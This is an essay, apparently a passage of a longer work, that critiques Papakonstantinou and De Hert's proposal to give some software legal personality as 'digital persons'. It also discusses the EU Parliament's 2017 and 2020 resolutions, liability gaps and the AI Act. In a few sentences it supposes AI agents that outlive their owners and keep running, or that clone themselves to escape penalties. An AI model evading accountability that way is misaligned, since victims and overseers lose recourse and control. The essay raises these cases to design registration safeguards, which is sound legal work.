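# Papakonstantinou and De Hert on legal personality for AI and "digital persons"

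## Legal personality and the Parliament's 2017 idea of electronic persons

Legal personality is the capacity to hold rights and duties in one's own name. A legal person can, for example, own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Human beings have legal personality, and so do companies, associations and states. Legal scholars have asked since the 1980s whether a computer system could have it too. Most of the early papers approached the question indirectly, through copyright and liability for accidents, as Novelli, Floridi and Sartor recount in *AI as Legal Persons*.

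In 2018 the law professors Vagelis Papakonstantinou and Paul De Hert proposed that the law recognise some computer programs as "digital persons", and in November 2020 they criticised the European Parliament for refusing legal personality to AI systems. Both teach at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel. The staff page *Vagelis Papakonstantinou* lists his fields as data protection, cybersecurity and the regulation of digital technologies, and *Paul De Hert* lists privacy and technology, human rights and criminal law. The Parliament had been more open to the idea on 16 February 2017, when it adopted a resolution, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), asking the European Commission, the EU's executive, to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons".

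### What a legal person is

Lawyers call a human being a natural person and an organization such as a company a legal person. Suppose a delivery company owns vans and rents a depot. A director signs the lease, but the company is the tenant. If a van injures a cyclist, the cyclist sues the company, the director hires a lawyer for it, and the company pays the compensation. The shareholders normally don't have to pay from their own savings. People perform all these acts, but the rights and debts belong to the company and stay with it when the director resigns.

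A company's personality is a legal fiction because the law treats the company as a person to serve a practical purpose. In *Legal Personhood*, Kurki (2023) shows how little the fiction requires with the example of Mary, a vet who founds a one-woman company, Mary Inc. She acquires a second set of rights and debts, separate from her private ones, and can sign contracts under either name, but no new being comes into existence.

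Companies do not get everything that humans get, though. Novelli and colleagues note that a company can make contracts and go to court through its administrators, but it cannot be a spouse or a child, and it has no data protection rights under EU law. A baby, by contrast, can own property and inherit, and the law protects her life and body far more strongly than it protects any company's interests, but a guardian has to act for her and nobody can hold her responsible for anything.

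Legal theorists disagree about how to describe these differences. The traditional view, which Kurki calls the Orthodox View, treats personality as a single status. An entity either has the capacity for rights and duties or is a thing. Kurki's own Bundle Theory treats personality as a cluster of items, and an entity can hold some of them without the rest. They include protection of life and liberty, the capacity to own property, immunity from being owned, access to the courts, the power to make contracts without a representative, and responsibility for crimes and other wrongs.

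Kurki points out that slaves in the United States before the Civil War were property for most purposes but answerable under criminal law, which is hard to explain if legal personality is a single on-off status. Kurki also discusses a Virginia statute that gives a small delivery robot on the pavement the rights and responsibilities of a pedestrian. If those words confer rights, the robot is already a legal person on one common version of the Orthodox View. Kurki doubts that they do (the same statute gives rights to bicycles), and on the Bundle Theory the robot would not be a legal person anyway, because a driver who crushed it would presumably compensate its owner. Kurki concedes that the theory leaves the border of legal personality blurred, because nobody can say exactly how many items make a person.

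Whatever its merits as a definition, the bundle view has a clear advantage for machines, because anyone who proposes personality for AI must specify which rights and duties it would include. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) proposes giving an autonomous agent with a fixed mission rights to continued existence, property and contract, and duties to keep to its mandate, be transparent, avoid systemic harm and maintain itself. Other agents would get different bundles. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025), however, describes limited, hybrid forms of personality as leading to incoherence. In one hybrid it discusses, society could grant personality at will, as it does to companies, but the rights would attach to a physical being, as they do for humans. This objection has some force, since the usual reason for granting companies personality so freely is that theirs is an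 artificial construct with no claim to human rights.

### Liability and the accountability gap

Most of the argument about AI personality is about compensation, and three kinds of liability come up repeatedly. Under fault-based liability, people pay for harm they caused by acting wrongly, typically harm they could have foreseen and avoided. Under strict liability, they pay without proof of fault. For robots, the European Parliament took this to require proof only of the damage and of a causal link between it and the robot's harmful functioning. Joint and several liability lets a victim claim the whole loss from any one of several liable parties, who then share it among themselves.

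Machines that behave in ways nobody foresaw cause problems mainly for fault-based liability. Koops, Hildebrandt and Jaquet-Chiffelle (2009) gave an early and careful account of this in *Bridging the accountability gap*. They wrote it for an EU-funded project on identity in the information society, when Hildebrandt was also a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel. They discussed "new entities" that operate at a growing distance from the people behind them: pseudonyms on eBay, avatars in online games, software agents and robots. They took the term "accountability gap" from a 2007 dissertation by Andreas Matthias, who argued that in a growing class of accidents, no human has enough control over the machine to take responsibility for what it did.

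Koops and colleagues separated three difficulties that later writers often treat as one. The first is determining the law, such as whether a contract stands when a software bug makes a buying agent pay more for a camera than its user intended, and whether the user can recover the loss from the programmer. The second is enforcing the law. The user may clearly be liable for the price but be anonymous or abroad, and finding him may cost more than the camera. The third, which they thought remote, would arise if a machine became self-conscious and could answer for its own conduct. Legal personality for the machine could settle whose contract it was, but it does little for enforcement unless the machine has money and the claimant can find it.

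The report then set out three strategies, in rough order of time.

- **Interpret and extend existing law.** A court can treat the user's general intention to trade through the agent as consent to each contract that the agent makes, and legislators can add specific rules for electronic agents. A user who fears the risk can set up a company to stand behind the agent. The weakness is that this treats the agent as a tool even when its user could not have predicted or prevented the purchase, which may scare people away from useful software.
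- **Limited personhood with strict liability.** The agent itself would owe the debt. A public register would identify it, and it would pay civil damages out of insurance and perhaps a small commission on each transaction. It would have no part in criminal guilt.
- **Full personhood.** The entity could be guilty of wrongdoing and could also claim rights such as free expression and a fair trial. The authors thought that this made sense only for an entity with self-consciousness.

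They concluded that existing law worked well enough for the agents of 2009, but that limited personhood with strict liability would probably be a good solution sooner or later, and perhaps sooner for software agents. The main technical objection they recorded was that an agent that changes its form and spreads across a network may be impossible to identify or locate. If the law has meanwhile released the human user from liability, the victim is worse off than before, with a debtor nobody can find. Humans would still have to represent the agent in court, since a program without intentions of its own cannot conduct a lawsuit.

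Seventeen years later the gap looks narrower in one respect. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes a system of registration and credentials for AI agents, attaches every obligation to an existing legal person. It cites the Multi-Agent Systems Report for the view that the question of personhood arises with agents that have no accountable principal, either by design or because they have outlived or become separated from one. Under the paper's scheme, an agent designed without a principal could not register. An agent that lost its principal would lose its authority, and every system under the scheme would then refuse it. The proposal is meant to keep both kinds of agent from acting, but it leaves open whether the law should recognise one as a person.

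### The resolution of February 2017

The European Parliament raised a similar concern in the recitals of its 2017 resolution, which give the reasons for its demands. It argued that the more autonomous a robot is, the less it resembles a tool in someone's hands. Existing rules work where a claimant can trace the harm to a human who could have foreseen and avoided it, but a robot that learns from its own experience may behave in ways no one could foresee. The EU's 1985 directive on defective products helps only victims who can prove a defect. The Parliament concluded that the traditional rules would not be enough to identify who must pay when a robot makes autonomous decisions.

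The earlier steps don't fully support that last one. Unforeseeable behaviour defeats a claim based on fault, but Parliament acknowledged in the same recitals that manufacturers, operators, owners and users could be strictly liable for what a robot does. A legislature could therefore close the gap by widening strict liability, without adding any new legal persons.

The draft recitals went further than the adopted ones. In *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, her draft report for the Parliament's Committee on Legal Affairs, Mady Delvaux (2016) stated that robots' autonomy made the ordinary liability rules insufficient. She called for new rules on how a machine itself could be partly or entirely responsible, and thought it increasingly urgent to ask whether robots should have a legal status. The adopted text leaves open whether the ordinary rules are sufficient, and the possible new rules it describes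 concern the liability of "various actors". It keeps the draft's open question of whether robots need a new legal category.

Electronic persons appear in paragraph 59, where the European Parliament asked the Commission to "explore, analyse and consider" all possible legal solutions when it assessed the impact of a future law. It gave six examples:

- (a) compulsory insurance for certain categories of robot, which producers or owners would take out much as car owners do;
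- (b) a compensation fund, with purposes beyond paying for damage that no insurance covers;
- (c) limited liability for a manufacturer, programmer, owner or user who pays into such a fund, or who jointly takes out insurance;
- (d) a choice between one general fund and a fund for each category of robot, and between a single fee at market launch and regular contributions;
- (e) a registration number in a public EU register, through which anyone dealing with the robot could look up its fund, the limits of liability for property damage, and the names of the contributors;
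- (f) a legal status of their own for robots "in the long run", under which the most advanced autonomous ones, if no others, could become electronic persons with a duty to make good the damage they cause. Electronic personality might also apply where robots make autonomous decisions or otherwise deal with third parties independently.

Together, (a) to (e) come close to building a company around the robot, with a fund, an entry in a public register, and backers whose liability is limited. That limit could hardly apply to personal injury, since paragraph 52 rules out restricting damages, other than for property, merely because a non-human agent caused the harm. Under (f), the robot itself would owe the victim compensation and would have to pay it from its own money.

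On the bundle view, this specifies little. The Parliament named one duty, to make good damage, and none of the rights that the duty presupposes. Kurki observes that an AI system which must pay compensation also has to be able to own property and be a party to transactions. He suggests assessing such proposals on three scales: how separate the system's assets are from its owner's, how far it can make contracts that nobody else may cancel, and how much of the responsibility it bears itself. Option (f) gives a rough position on responsibility but does not mention assets. It implies independent dealings with third parties but does not specify who could undo them. It also leaves open who would represent the robot in court and whether its manufacturer and owner would still be liable alongside it. Andrejs Mamikins (2017), a Socialist member explaining his vote, understood electronic personality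 as a way to compensate victims when human responsibility "cannot be fully attributed". That is a sensible reading, but paragraph 59 does not contain this condition.

The European Parliament's idea also covered only a narrow range of systems. A smart robot had to have "at least a minor physical support", while the ability to learn was optional. A trading program on a server would not have qualified, however autonomous it was. By contrast, the digital persons that Papakonstantinou and De Hert proposed in 2018 were to be computer programs.

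None of this gave robots any rights. Paragraph 56 states that "at least at the present stage" responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot. Once the responsible parties are known, their liability should in principle reflect the instructions they gave and the robot's degree of autonomy, and a trainer's responsibility should increase with the length of the robot's training. The annex, which sets out what the Parliament wanted in the directive, recommends a register, compulsory insurance and a supplementary fund but does not include electronic persons, so robots would have remained things in law even if the Commission had drafted everything in it.

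The Commission could decline Parliament's recommendations as long as it gave reasons, as the European Parliament (2017) explained in its press release. It replied on 16 May 2017 with a paper that, according to the National Law Review, announced initiatives affecting product liability and product safety, certification and insurance schemes for autonomous cars, and research funding.

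## The 2018 proposal for digital persons

In *Structuring modern life running on software* (2018), Papakonstantinou and De Hert proposed a third category, the digital person, alongside the natural person and the legal person. The seven-page article appeared in *Computer Law & Security Review* eighteen months after the European Parliament's resolution. Its subtitle limits the proposal to "(some) computer programs".

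Their abstract opens with three news items: Saudi Arabia had granted nationality to a robot, Japan had hosted the first "clash of robots", and Bill Gates had suggested that robots pay taxes. This is a weak start. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, calls the Saudi grant a publicity stunt and the robot, Sophia, essentially a chatbot with a silicone face. A state can also tax robots by sending the bill to their owners. The main argument doesn't depend on these events, though. It runs roughly like this:

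1. The law treats software as intellectual property, but software has outgrown that treatment and has taken on a life of its own. (The authors add that it does not matter that this life is imaginary today.)
2. The law created legal persons by fiction for a much weaker reason, the human wish for profit.
3. Software serves profit too, since the world's most valued corporations are software companies, and it has artificial life in addition.
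4. The law therefore has more reason to create digital persons than it had to create companies, and the division into natural and legal persons should become threefold.

### Why companies became persons

The claim about profit fits at most the modern business company, which is only part of the history of legal persons. *Beyond Personhood* (Baeyaert, 2025) recounts that Roman law already let municipalities and religious institutions act as single persons. Guilds and charitable trusts also came before the modern corporation. The usual purposes were limited risk and continuity, so that a guild, for example, could keep its hall after all its founders had died. Papakonstantinou himself, in *Should we grant Tax Numbers to Robots?* (2021), a lecture at the University of Patras, traced legal persons to ancient Rome and only their current form to the nineteenth century.

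This history supports one of Papakonstantinou and De Hert's claims, that legislatures have created persons for various practical reasons and never required a mind. Chesterman agrees that most legal systems could give AI systems personality, although he thinks none should now. But the older legal persons also solved a problem for people who needed to hold property or debts together. Szabolcs Korba raised this objection at a conference summarised in ELTE's *The legal status of AI* (2025). He argued that company personality grew out of an economic need to manage collective assets and limit liability, and that no equivalent "urgent social constraint" exists for AI.

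The wealth of software companies supports Korba more than the proposal, because these companies got rich while software was their property and ordinary companies were the legal persons. Artificial life doesn't support the proposal either, if it is imaginary. A legal fiction can still be worth having, but then the case for it depends on what a digital person could do that a company can't.

### The comparison with software copyright

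In Boye's *EU forsøger at gentage GDPR-modellen for AI* (2021), an interview for the Danish publication DataTech, Papakonstantinou also gave a historical argument for writing new law instead of adapting the old. To protect software, lawyers of the 1960s and 1970s fitted it into copyright, although a program is not much like a book or a piece of music. The result, he said, is a mixture of copyright and patents that produces many lawsuits and basically does not work. European legislators of the same period wrote entirely new law for data protection. Fifty years later it had become the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, which other countries have taken as a model.

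In *Refusing to award legal personality to AI* (2020), Papakonstantinou and De Hert took the comparison from Frits Hondius, an early figure in European data protection law. In 1980 Hondius sorted the legal problems of computers by how much new law they needed. Contract liability needed none, intellectual property needed some reform, and data protection needed an entirely new body of law. With hindsight, Papakonstantinou and De Hert suspected that software should have had its own new intellectual property right, like the one the EU later created for databases.

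The argument is that new law sometimes works better than stretched old law, which is plausible. But neither of its success stories, data protection and the database right, involved a new kind of person. Data protection law gives rights to individuals and puts duties on the companies and public bodies that process their data, and the database right is a form of property. A new AI statute that bound only existing persons would follow these precedents at least as well as the digital person does. There is a related tension in the lecture, where Papakonstantinou described data protection as "something out of nothing" and legal persons as a gradual development. He then described the digital person as both, even though his model for it was the legal person.

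### Registration, ownership and the individual

The lecture also proposes that a government give a piece of software a unique number, such as a tax number, and the right to exist and transact. Any natural person willing to complete the administrative steps could then "create" and "own" a digital person.

Suppose Eleni, a translator, has a program that takes orders, translates short documents and sends invoices. She registers it as a digital person and it receives a number. Customers now contract with it, and their fees go into its account. Eleni could get nearly the same result today by founding a one-woman company, like Kurki's Mary Inc., and transferring the program to it. Chesterman prefers this route if AI systems need a corporate structure at all, since the usual rules on limited liability would then apply. However, Eleni's company would own the program, whereas in the lecture's scheme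 the program would be the person and Eleni would own it.

The meaning of "own" is unclear here. A shareholder owns shares in a company but has no right to take its property. If Eleni owns her digital person as she owns her laptop, she can delete it while it still owes people money, so its legal personality does little to protect them. If she owns something more like shares, the law has to specify who controls the code and who may switch the digital person off. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* distinguishes an owner, who may transfer, modify or destroy an asset at will, from a guardian, who must manage a ward's affairs for the ward's benefit, much as a board of directors does for a company. Papakonstantinou used the word "own", but his comparison with companies requires something closer to guardianship, at least while the digital person has debts.

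His main reason for the scheme was to empower individuals. He argued that people face the digital world with the same legal tools they had in the Middle Ages or earlier. Corporations have taken over intellectual property and the law of legal persons, and most individuals take part in the digital economy only by holding shares. He wanted to give individuals "new tools (not rights)".

The aim is attractive, but the mechanism doesn't secure it. Individuals can already found companies, and by his own account that did not stop corporations from taking over the form. Software is also much easier to multiply than companies. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson, who opposes any legal personality for artefacts, warns in *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy* (2026) that anything people can manufacture and quickly replicate would, if given responsibility, become "just a vector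 of power for capital". Eleni might register one program while a large platform has its staff register a million. The lecture gives natural persons the right of creation. This would help if they could not act for an employer or sell the result, but the lecture includes neither restriction.

### Who would run a digital person

Critics object that companies stay under human control in a way that AI systems may not. Baeyaert points out that a company has shareholders, directors and officers with legal duties, while a system that modifies itself can produce outputs that even its developers did not foresee. Chesterman similarly argues that a company is made up of people, so its decisions ultimately trace back to them, whereas an AI system may be opaque even to its makers.

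Papakonstantinou and De Hert wrote in 2020 that humans would run AI just as they run corporations. Papakonstantinou told Boye that a digital person would not escape human control, because the people behind it would answer for its actions, as they do in a company or an NGO.

I think the objection is right but relies too much on foresight. A bank's directors don't foresee every trade that their employees or software make, yet the law attributes those trades to the bank. A company has a set of offices, so someone has authority to sign, someone has a duty to supervise, and someone can dismiss an employee who keeps making bad trades. Papakonstantinou and De Hert's reply assumes that digital persons would have such offices but does not define them. If Eleni has to approve every contract, the program only prepares paperwork and she might as well sign in her own name. If it contracts alone, she runs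 it only in the sense that she can correct or stop it afterwards. This is a problem for the 2018 argument in particular, because whoever runs a program has less control over it the more it has a life of its own.

### Which programs, and which copy

The proposal needs a test for what the word "some" in the subtitle covers, but the abstract does not give one. A slide in the Papakonstantinou lecture places a wide range of things around the idea of the digital person: "You", a digital persona, a software agent, a robot and an intelligent agent. The 2020 post adds only that AI inside hardware would most likely need different treatment from pure software.

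A test may not be necessary. Registrars don't assess a company's intelligence before they register it, and on the lecture's account even a spreadsheet macro could qualify if someone completed the paperwork. That would be workable and consistent with the company model. But then "some" just means "registered", and software's artificial life has no role in deciding which programs become persons.

Copying and updating make it hard to say what counts as the same AI system. One system may run on servers in several countries, and it is unclear when an update is like an individual learning something and when it is like one individual turning into another. A company can replace its directors, staff and premises and remain the same company, because its identity depends on an entry in a register. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* counts this as an advantage of company-style personality for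 AI, because lawmakers can stipulate which software, hardware and outputs the person's rights and duties cover without resolving when one system becomes another.

They would still need a workable stipulation. If Eleni runs her program on two servers and both copies accept orders, do both bind the same digital person? If she gives a friend a copy without the number, that copy is presumably ordinary software, but a customer can't tell this from its behaviour. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* suggests that registrars could verify agents with code hashes, short fingerprints computed from the code. A hash changes whenever the code does, so the register would have to record each update or accept a chain of versions.

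The same paper focuses more on evasion. An agent facing a penalty could clone itself and obtain new credentials, much as the people behind an indebted company sometimes abandon it and start a "phoenix company". One possible rule counts an agent as new only if it starts from default settings, with separate cryptographic keys and nothing carried over from an earlier agent's state. Another gives new agents the reputation of the agents that created them. Rules like these could help with digital persons, but assigning a tax number doesn't establish them. In the Boye interview, Papakonstantinou proposed trying the whole idea in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised small-scale setting like those regulators had used for financial technology. The sandbox would be a good place to test how the scheme handles copying.

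### Two alternatives from 2025

Two papers from 2025 would also give some AI systems legal personality, but they disagree about which systems and what kind.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, starts from a practical problem. If an AI agent earns enough to pay for its own servers, it could keep running after its owner dies and harm someone years later, leaving the victim with nobody to sue. The researchers propose making the agent itself answerable, possibly through a registered title to do business that a court could seize. They consider a simpler rule, that every AI system must have a responsible human or company, but find it insufficient. Owners die or hide behind anonymous companies, and an owner who does turn up may argue that he could not foresee what the system did. In their account, a community assigns the status because it is useful, regardless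 of whether the agent is conscious.

In *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, two lawyers and a philosopher instead ask which status for AI would keep the law as a whole free of contradictions. They conclude that the systems of 2025 should remain legal objects, since personality would strain the law more than it would help. For a limited class of future systems with sufficiently human-like abilities, they tentatively favour the kind of legal personality that humans have, with basic rights that a state cannot withdraw whenever policy changes. They expect pressure for this to come from people who want to marry their robots, leave them an inheritance or set them free.

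Papakonstantinou and De Hert think company-style personality would be inadequate for AI systems. A court can dissolve a company but not the person who owns it. If a company were set up in an AI system's name, the company would be the legal person, and the system would remain an object with no right to control it. The company's rights could also be revoked and would not include rights such as liberty.

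The two papers even disagree about ships. Maritime law lets a court arrest a ship and sell it to pay a claim when the owner is out of reach, and the DeepMind researchers treat this as a precedent for making an AI agent a defendant. According to the other paper, the ship never acquires legal standing, and the procedure is a way to reach the property of absent or unknown owners. I find this reading more convincing. It also suggests that a court could seize an AI agent's assets even if the agent is not a legal person.

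Digital persons are closer to the DeepMind proposal, since both rely on registration and justify the status by its usefulness. The main difference is that a digital person starts with a human owner and becomes ownerless only if that owner dies or disappears. Under company law, a dead shareholder's shares pass to the heirs, and digital persons could follow the same rule. The Grandpa objection is weaker here than it first appears. Those who raised it concede that the gap between an AI system and its company might not matter if the aim were mainly to provide a defendant, and Papakonstantinou and De Hert wanted a status much like a company's. But if software ever literally acquired a life of its own, a status that lets a human "own" it would be hard to defend.

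## The 2020 critique of the European Parliament

On 20 October 2020 the European Parliament adopted three resolutions on AI, covering ethics, civil liability and intellectual property. Five weeks later Papakonstantinou and De Hert (2020) replied on the European Law Blog that the Parliament had analysed the problems well but rejected the best solution, legal personality. They described all three resolutions as "adamant" on this point, but in their conclusion they correctly wrote that two of the three had addressed it.

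- In the European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), members considered it "not necessary" to give AI systems legal personality, because the harm they cause nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them.
- In the European Parliament's *Intellectual property rights for the development of artificial intelligence technologies* (2020), members opposed legal personality for AI because it could reduce the motivation of human creators.
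- The ethics resolution is silent. Neither the recommendations nor the draft regulation in the committee text, the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on a framework of ethical aspects* (2020), mention legal personality. The official summary of the adopted version, the European Parliament's *Framework of ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies* (2020), doesn't either. The committee simply gave every duty to existing persons, by defining developers, deployers and users of AI as natural or legal persons.

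"Not necessary" is also a fairly mild refusal. Mocanu (2022), in *Gradient Legal Personhood for AI Systems*, thought it was too early to conclude that the EU had abandoned the 2017 idea for good, since the Parliament had suggested electronic persons only for "the long run".

### Hondius's test for new law

Papakonstantinou and De Hert began with Frits Hondius's 1980 work on computers and the law. Hondius gave three criteria for recognising a problem that needs entirely new law:

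1. The problem falls outside every existing branch of law, or it falls under several branches and none of them resolves all of it.
2. It is important, affects broad sections of society and is likely to last.
3. The new law results in basic principles that the country's constitutional and legal system sanctions.

Papakonstantinou and De Hert argued that AI meets all three, citing the Parliament's ethics resolution. In it, the Parliament said that consumer, employment, data protection, product safety and anti-discrimination law might be inadequate. It also described AI's effects on business, jobs, transport and health. Finally, it asked for a framework that reflects the EU treaties and the Charter of Fundamental Rights.

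The second criterion is easy to accept. The authors went further than their source on the first. The Parliament noted "concerns" that these laws "may no longer be fit for purpose", and in the next recital it asked for a framework that would only close existing loopholes. The evidence for the third criterion is weaker still, because wanting new AI law to respect the Charter doesn't establish that legal personality would. Mocanu points out that this criterion is awkward for any legal innovation, since an innovation changes the system that is supposed to sanction it. She nevertheless thinks the question of AI's legal status arguably meets all three.

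Even if it does, the test only establishes that AI needs new law, not that the new law should create a new kind of person. Hondius's example of entirely new law was data protection, which consists of special terms, principles, individual rights and a public agency to enforce them. The Parliament requested something similar for AI in the ethics resolution. Papakonstantinou and De Hert dismissed its framework as a set of patches on old law, "new only by name", and later in the same post objected that it copied data protection. These objections conflict, because if the Parliament did copy data protection, it chose the kind of law that Hondius counted as entirely new.

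### Conscience

The annex to the civil liability resolution contains a draft regulation. According to one of its recitals, legislators should first make clear that AI systems have "neither legal personality nor human conscience" and exist only to serve people. Papakonstantinou and De Hert replied that if the Parliament meant to make personality depend on conscience, it was wrong, because companies and associations are legal persons without having a conscience.

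Papakonstantinou and De Hert are right about companies. Michael O'Flaherty, then director of the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, used the same comparison when he told a Vatican symposium that nothing makes legal personality for AI impossible (O’Flaherty (2021), in *AI and the law*). But their reply works only if the Parliament denied AI personality because it lacks a conscience, and the Parliament's sentence lists the two side by side without deriving one from the other. Elsewhere in the passage, members observed that many AI systems are not so different from other technologies and that most handle trivial tasks, apparently to make AI sound ordinary. They gave their reason for refusing personality in paragraph 7, where they argued that a person or company is nearly always behind the harm. Whether that person can be found is a separate dispute about liability. A reader can agree with everything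 Papakonstantinou and De Hert wrote about conscience and still accept paragraph 7.

The company example also shows only that lacking a conscience does not rule out legal personality. Lifts have no conscience either, and nobody proposes to make them legal persons, so the case for giving AI legal personality needs a separate argument.

### Protecting human creators

On intellectual property, Papakonstantinou and De Hert accused the Parliament of refusing AI legal personality simply to protect the professional rights of human creators. They called this protectionism and considered it "doomed to fail" because, in their view, state protection has always failed its intended recipients in the long run. They cited the former telephone monopolies in the EU as an example.

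A single example is weak support for "always", and the telephone monopolies aren't a close match, because legal barriers kept their competitors out of the market, while refusing personality to AI keeps nothing out. If a studio generates a thousand advertising jingles with a program and no copyright exists in them, the studio can still sell them, but its rivals may copy them for free. Composers gain a small advantage because the state withholds an exclusive right from the studio. Copyright is itself a form of state protection, so a consistent opponent of protectionism should hesitate to extend it to AI output.

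The Parliament's reasoning also has a gap. The economic worry behind it, according to an amendment in Parltrack's *10 Amendments of Brando BENIFEI related to 2020/2015(INI)*, is that AI creations could distort prices and pay to the detriment of human creators and concentrate the market in favour of AI owners. But uncopyrighted jingles can also undercut a composer, perhaps more severely, and legislators could give the studio copyright in the jingles without making its program a person. The Parliament's legal affairs committee seems to have seen that copyright and personality are separate questions, since it also wanted protection for technical creations generated by AI, to encourage investment, according to Digital Watch's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee adopts reports on AI*. That position is hard to reconcile with a simple charge of protectionism.

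Legal personality would not make an AI system an inventor either. Papakonstantinou and De Hert noted the European Patent Office's ruling that only natural persons qualify. Companies own many patents, but their employees are the inventors. A digital person modelled on a company could therefore own a patent and still need to name a human as inventor.

The legal position has changed little since. In 2021 a board of appeal at the patent office upheld the refusal to accept an AI inventor. In March 2026 the European Parliament adopted a further resolution, *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence*, by 460 votes to 71. According to the law firm DDG, Parliament reiterated that copyright rests on human authorship and that content generated entirely by AI should not qualify. None of this refutes the prediction that the policy would fail to protect human creators in the long run. Creators'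 incomes would be better evidence on that question than the survival of the rule.

### The charge of copying the GDPR

Under the GDPR, a "controller" decides why and how to process personal data, and a "processor" processes it on the controller's behalf. The "data subjects", the people the data describes, have rights such as access and correction, and a national authority supervises the processing. Papakonstantinou and De Hert saw the same scheme in the ethics resolution. They likened its developer to the controller and its deployer to the processor. The resolution also set out general principles such as safety, transparency and accountability, and would have required each member state to designate a supervisory authority.

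In a second post, *Post GDPR EU laws and their GDPR mimesis* (European Law Blog, 2021), Papakonstantinou and De Hert called the pattern "GDPR mimesis" and added more parallels. For example, the proposed risk assessments resembled the GDPR's impact assessments, and the certificate of ethical compliance resembled its data protection seal. They developed the criticism further in a 2022 article, *The Regulation of Digital Technologies in the EU*.

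Most of the parallels are convincing, but the 2021 post also matches the "user" of AI with the data subject, and that parallel fails. A data subject is the person the law protects, while a user in the committee's draft has duties, including a duty to demonstrate that a high-risk system meets the safety requirements. A loan applicant rejected by a bank's system is much more like a data subject, and she need not be a user. The draft also reserves most of its duties for high-risk technologies, whereas the GDPR covers nearly all processing of personal data.

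Papakonstantinou and De Hert argued that data protection law, though successful, was the wrong model for AI. Data protection serves a single human right, while AI is "a methodology or a procedure for doing things" that will spread through every private and public activity. They said nobody could map its reach well enough to regulate it in one statute. They also warned in 2021 that the same company might be a controller under one act, a "data holder" under another and a developer under a third. That complaint about complexity is fair, although digital persons would add another category.

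### The flexibility argument

Papakonstantinou and De Hert regarded flexibility as the first and most important advantage of legal personality. Once AI systems were legal persons, civil, tax, employment, criminal and competition law could each treat them under its own rules, as each already does with companies. In Boye's interview, Papakonstantinou added that legislators in each field would find this easier if they had a clear entity to refer to. The second advantage was proximity, meaning that each affected individual would have a local entity to deal with.

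If Eleni's translation program from the previous section were a digital person, each field of law could decide separately how to treat it. Tax officials could decide whether to tax its fees separately from her salary, employment lawyers whether it may hire a human proofreader, and competition authorities whether an agreement on prices between two of her digital persons counts as a cartel.

But legislators can already write different rules for AI in different fields. They can tax Eleni on the program's income or restrict the use of software in hiring without making any software a person. Sometimes flexibility even requires disregarding legal personality. EU competition law generally treats a parent company and a subsidiary under its control as one undertaking, so two companies in the same group can't form a cartel with each other. Personality would be useful as a common name to attach rules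 to across fields, but it would also require deciding what that name means in each field.

Papakonstantinou and De Hert presented flexibility as the alternative to a supervisory authority, but they understated how much the Parliament agreed with them. In the civil liability resolution, members acknowledged that the diversity of AI systems makes a single solution difficult. They preferred sector-specific rules but thought a common framework was also necessary. The ethics draft did not override existing or future sectoral legislation, and it required the new authorities to cooperate with sectoral ones.

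### The AI Act

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024. The Act does not give AI systems legal personality. The table compares its main features with those of the GDPR and the committee's 2020 draft.

| | GDPR | 2020 ethics draft | AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who has duties | Controllers and processors | Developers, deployers and users | Mainly providers and deployers, also importers and distributors |
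| Treatment of risk | Basic duties for nearly all processing, more for risky processing | Most duties only for high-risk technologies | Banned practices, high-risk systems, systems with transparency duties, and the rest; separate rules for general-purpose models |
| Supervision | National data protection authorities | One supervisory authority in each member state | National market surveillance authorities; the Commission for general-purpose models |
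| Companies outside the EU | Many must appoint a representative in the EU | Covered if any part of the technology is developed, deployed or used in the EU | Providers of high-risk systems and most general-purpose models must appoint a representative in the EU |

Papakonstantinou and De Hert's expectation of another GDPR was about half right. Like the GDPR, the AI Act has its own set of actors, national authorities, a European board and representatives for foreign providers. However, its central mechanism comes from product safety law. The provider of a high-risk system has to put it through a conformity assessment and attach a CE marking, much as a toy manufacturer does. Individuals get far fewer rights than under the GDPR. They can complain to an authority and demand an explanation of some decisions that rely on high-risk systems.

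The authors also feared an authority with an "opaque legal mandate" to monitor "any and all AI". That did not happen. Authorities that already supervise products such as medical devices generally also supervise the AI in them, and the Act imposes few or no duties on most ordinary software. Much of the flexibility the authors wanted was therefore possible without digital persons.

Papakonstantinou was more accurate when he told Boye that he did not believe an EU law could reach the necessary level of detail at the first attempt. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, and legislators had to add one during the negotiations, as chatbots spread. This is good evidence against trying to settle everything in one statute, but it is not evidence for legal personality, because nobody could have learned from a digital person's registration number how to test a general-purpose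 model before release.

The bluntest prediction in the 2020 post was that a disguised GDPR "simply will not work for AI". This is still hard to judge, because the EU is phasing in the AI Act's duties over several years and the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026.

### Separate national rules and the single market

If every field of law made its own rules for digital persons, many of those rules would be national, since member states largely control their own tax, employment and criminal law. Boye asked Papakonstantinou whether this would conflict with the EU's aim of a single digital market. Papakonstantinou accepted that laws would differ across the EU but called this normal. He argued that a single model makes sense for a single phenomenon, but AI would be everywhere. In the civil liability resolution, by contrast, the Parliament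 wanted full harmonisation through a regulation that applies directly in every member state, because digital services and data cross borders so quickly.

Papakonstantinou has a point about ordinary rules, since companies already cope with different tax rates and dismissal laws in different member states. Legal status is harder to confine to one country, because a legal person created there can do business in another. Burri (2018), in *Free Movement of Algorithms*, argued that an AI system with legal personality under one member state's law could invoke the EU's freedom of establishment, the right to set up business in other member states.

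In *Centros*, a 1999 company law case, a Danish couple founded a company in Britain, which had no minimum capital requirement for such companies, and then tried to register a branch in Denmark, where they planned to do all their business. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that Denmark could not refuse. If Burri is right, Eleni could likewise register her program in whichever member state demands the smallest reserves, and her customers in Denmark would have to accept it with those reserves. The EU could prevent this with common minimum rules on registration, assets and representation, but that would require a detailed EU law on digital persons, the kind Papakonstantinou doubted the EU could get right at the first attempt.

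### Concessions and the regulatory sandbox

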